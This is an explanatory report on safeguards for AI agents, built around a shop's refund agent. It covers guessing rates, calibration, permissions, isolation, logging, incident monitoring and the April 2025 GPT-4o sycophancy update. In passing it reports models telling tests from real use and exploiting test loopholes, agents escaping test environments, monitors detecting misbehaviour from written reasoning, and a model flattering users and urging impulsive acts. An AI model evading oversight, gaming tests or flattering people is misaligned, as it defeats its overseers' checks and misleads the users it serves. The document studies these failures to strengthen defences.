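The confirmation step has to be selective. If each check takes two minutes, checking all 1,000 daily requests would take about 33 hours, while checking only the 100 that exceed $50 would take 3 hours and 20 minutes. The employee should see the order data as well as the agent's summary, since the summary may repeat a customer's false claim.

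The shop can write a rule that temporarily extends what the agent may do without approval. If a manufacturer recalls a heater, for example, the agent could refund up to $200 for that model. The rule has to use the shop's own list of recalls, because customers can claim a recall that never happened.

These limits protect the shop's money better than they protect customers. A wrongly refused refund costs the shop nothing and doesn't trigger a spending limit, so customers need a way to appeal to a person, and staff should check a random sample of refusals. The limits in this example also depend on the task being narrow. An agent with a web browser can do almost anything that a website allows, so giving it only a few tools doesn't limit it much.

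### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

The refund service can reject a forbidden amount, but it can't tell whether the lamp was broken. The shop therefore needs the agent to escalate cases it can't judge, which current models do not do reliably.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests this with factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. Among the questions that a model does not answer correctly, it measures the share on which the model gives a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none:

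guessing rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20 has a guessing rate of 50 percent. In the firm's autumn 2026 tests, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4 percent.

Knowing more does not make a model better at recognising what it doesn't know. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in the test, at 68 percent. Its net score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, was 46, so it must have answered about 22 percent of the questions wrongly. This implies a guessing rate of about 69 percent, meaning that when it didn't give the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of declining to answer. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a guessing rate of 11 percent, so it got only about 59 percent right but about 5 percent wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's tendency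 to decline is safer for an agent that can ask a human.

Rates have fallen quickly for some models. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports a rate of 88 percent for Google's leading model in November 2025. OpenAI's rate fell from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions in October, so earlier and later figures are not strictly comparable.

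One cause is the way developers score models. When it launched the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that grading without a penalty for wrong answers encourages models to attempt every question. If a model has a probability p of being right, a guess earns p points on average and declining earns none, so guessing always pays. If a wrong answer costs one point, a guess earns

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

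and pays only when p is above 50 percent.

The refund agent needs a stricter threshold. If a correct automatic decision saves $2 of staff time and a wrong refund costs $38, the agent should act only when its confidence that the decision is correct is above 38 / (2 + 38) = 95 percent. This works only if that confidence is calibrated.

Training can improve calibration. Sisodia (2026), in *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems*, describes a method by Damani and colleagues at MIT in which the model states a confidence q with each answer and receives

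reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model is right 60 percent of the time on some kind of question. Stating 100 percent costs it 0.4 points on average, and stating 60 percent costs 0.24, the lowest possible amount. On one set of questions, the method cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.37 to 0.03 without reducing accuracy. On unfamiliar kinds of question it also improved calibration, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning (training by reward) made calibration worse.

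### Recommended safeguards and the evidence for them

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes safeguards but makes no specific policy recommendations. It finds that testing before release has become less reliable, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. This makes safeguards that work while a model is in use more important.

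An expert meeting in Singapore in May 2026 produced a consensus document with ten principles for managing agents. They include giving an agent only the permissions it needs, keeping auditable records, being able to interrupt the agent, and maintaining human oversight. The document also calls for research on isolating agents and responding to incidents. It acknowledges that the evidence for its principles varies considerably, with the largest gaps in multi-agent systems.

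*Restricted permissions* have the clearest justification. Zhu and Cai explain that when an agent acts through a defined software command, the receiving service can check who sent it, test whether it is valid and record it. The limit then holds whatever the model produces, as in the refund example. This argument is based on the system's design and does not show how much harm still occurs within the limits. Common standards for connecting agents to tools make the tools easier to use, but they don't establish that an agent should have access to them.

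*Isolation* means running an agent in an environment without access to other systems, so that its mistakes don't affect them. This works only as long as the agent can't get out. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that agents had got out of test environments.

*Human approval* has weaker support. People can catch errors that no rule covers, but automation bias makes them likely to approve whatever a usually reliable system proposes. A human check failed when a remote employee wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals. Zhu and Cai warn against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control. Approval is most useful when requests are few and the person can check the facts independently.

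There is some experimental evidence on *logging*. Sisodia summarises an OpenAI study that tested how well a monitor could detect misbehaviour in 13 evaluations. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning did substantially better in nearly all settings than those that saw only its actions. The refund agent's log should therefore include any reasoning the model writes out. A log helps only if somebody reads it, and logging an irreversible action does not prevent it.

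*Remedy* means correcting the harm and compensating those affected. Zhu and Cai note that an agent may harm people who never used it or agreed to it, so they need to be told and have a way to object. Among the systems they reviewed, evidence that agents can act in more places was stronger than evidence that agents can recover from failures. A shop can reverse a refund or pay one late, but for many other tasks nobody has shown that a remedy would work.

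### Who can see what goes wrong

Monitoring a general-purpose model is difficult partly because different organisations hold different parts of the evidence.

| Data | Example from the refund agent | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Usage data | How many requests arrive, what they are about and how often the model declines | The company that provides the model |
| Application data | Refunds that staff reversed, customer complaints | The shop |
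| Incident data | A news report of fraud, a lawsuit, a report to an authority | Public databases, courts and regulators |

The provider can read the agent's answers but doesn't know whether the lamp was broken. The shop eventually finds out, often after delays like those in hospitals, but can't see whether other shops have the same problem. Incident databases include only cases that somebody noticed and reported.

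Combining the data would reveal more, but it would mean sharing private messages. This conflict is sharpest for the conversations where monitoring matters most, such as those about suicide, because companies have a strong reason to study them and users have a strong reason to want them kept private. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 500 million weekly users, that would be 750,000 people.

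Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in 2024, analyses usage without requiring staff to read individual chats. It works in four steps:

1. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details.
2. Software groups similar summaries.
3. A language model writes a title and a description for each group.
4. Analysts see the groups, but only those above a minimum size.

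Software still processes every chat, so privacy depends on the summaries leaving out private details. Clio is also better at finding common problems than rare ones, because it reports only groups that reach a minimum size. If the minimum were 1,000 conversations, a fault that affected 40 of the shop's customers would not appear as a group of its own. Like other usage data, Clio's results don't show what happened after a chat ended.

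Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the EU's AI Act requires incident reports from providers and deployers of high-risk systems, and from providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. A company that only uses such a model has no reporting duty under the rules for those models. California's reporting law, and New York's from 2027, apply to a handful of developers and to extreme events such as catastrophic harm or loss of control. None of these laws creates a consolidated public record of incidents.

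### Classifying incidents

Reported incidents can rise because systems have become more dangerous, because more people use them or because journalists pay more attention. To separate these causes, Mengesha and colleagues first ask a precise question of the form "Among these people or conversations, how many suffer this harm per year?" They then estimate how exposure (the number of occasions on which the harm could occur) and the harm per occasion change over time.

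| | Harm per occasion rising | Harm per occasion falling |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Exposure falling | Concentrating | Receding |

They applied this method to conversations in which US users sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and counted those in which a chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. From 2024 to 2025, the estimated number of support-seeking conversations rose from 4 million to 12 million, and the number with a harmful response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The harmful share therefore fell from 60 to about 33 percent. The method classed the trend as "mitigating", though the number of conversations with a harmful response grew by about two thirds. Matching reports in one news-based database rose from 2 to 12 over the same period, which on its own would suggest a rapidly growing danger.

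The result is uncertain. After allowing for errors in the estimates, Mengesha and colleagues gave "mitigating" a weight of 59 percent, "escalating" 10 percent, and no clear classification 32 percent. They also applied OpenAI's figures to every chatbot, because other companies had not published theirs. OpenAI measured its shares of undesired responses on deliberately challenging conversations, so the true number of harmful responses was probably lower.

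Mengesha and colleagues could not use the method to classify trends for cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't announce their attempts and many failed attacks go unreported. Comparing two years also hides a problem that appears and disappears within one of them, like the one OpenAI caused in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and by the next day it had reached all users. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

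The update combined several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Reinforcement learning trains a model to give answers that score well on several *reward signals*, which measure qualities such as correctness and safety. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

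Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the main training signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. Training on the main signal alone favours the honest answer. Averaging the two signals gives the honest answer 0.6 and the flattering one 0.7, so training then favours flattery.

Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. The safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy and was researching emotional reliance on chatbots, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy.

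Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The user trial was a weak check because, like the new reward signal, it largely measured whether people liked the answers. A model that had learned to please users would be expected to pass.

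OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback over the next two days. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation), which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The problem lasted about four days in a service that had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A slower staged release would have exposed fewer people only if OpenAI had measured something other than user satisfaction.

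In an unlimited domain, a new use can become common without anyone extending the ODD, as this case also shows. OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus. Flattery about a holiday plan does little harm, but flattery can seriously harm someone who is considering giving up medication.

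In 2025 OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and publish the known limitations of each update. In 2026 OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, but it is not clear that the changes promised in 2025 were the reason.
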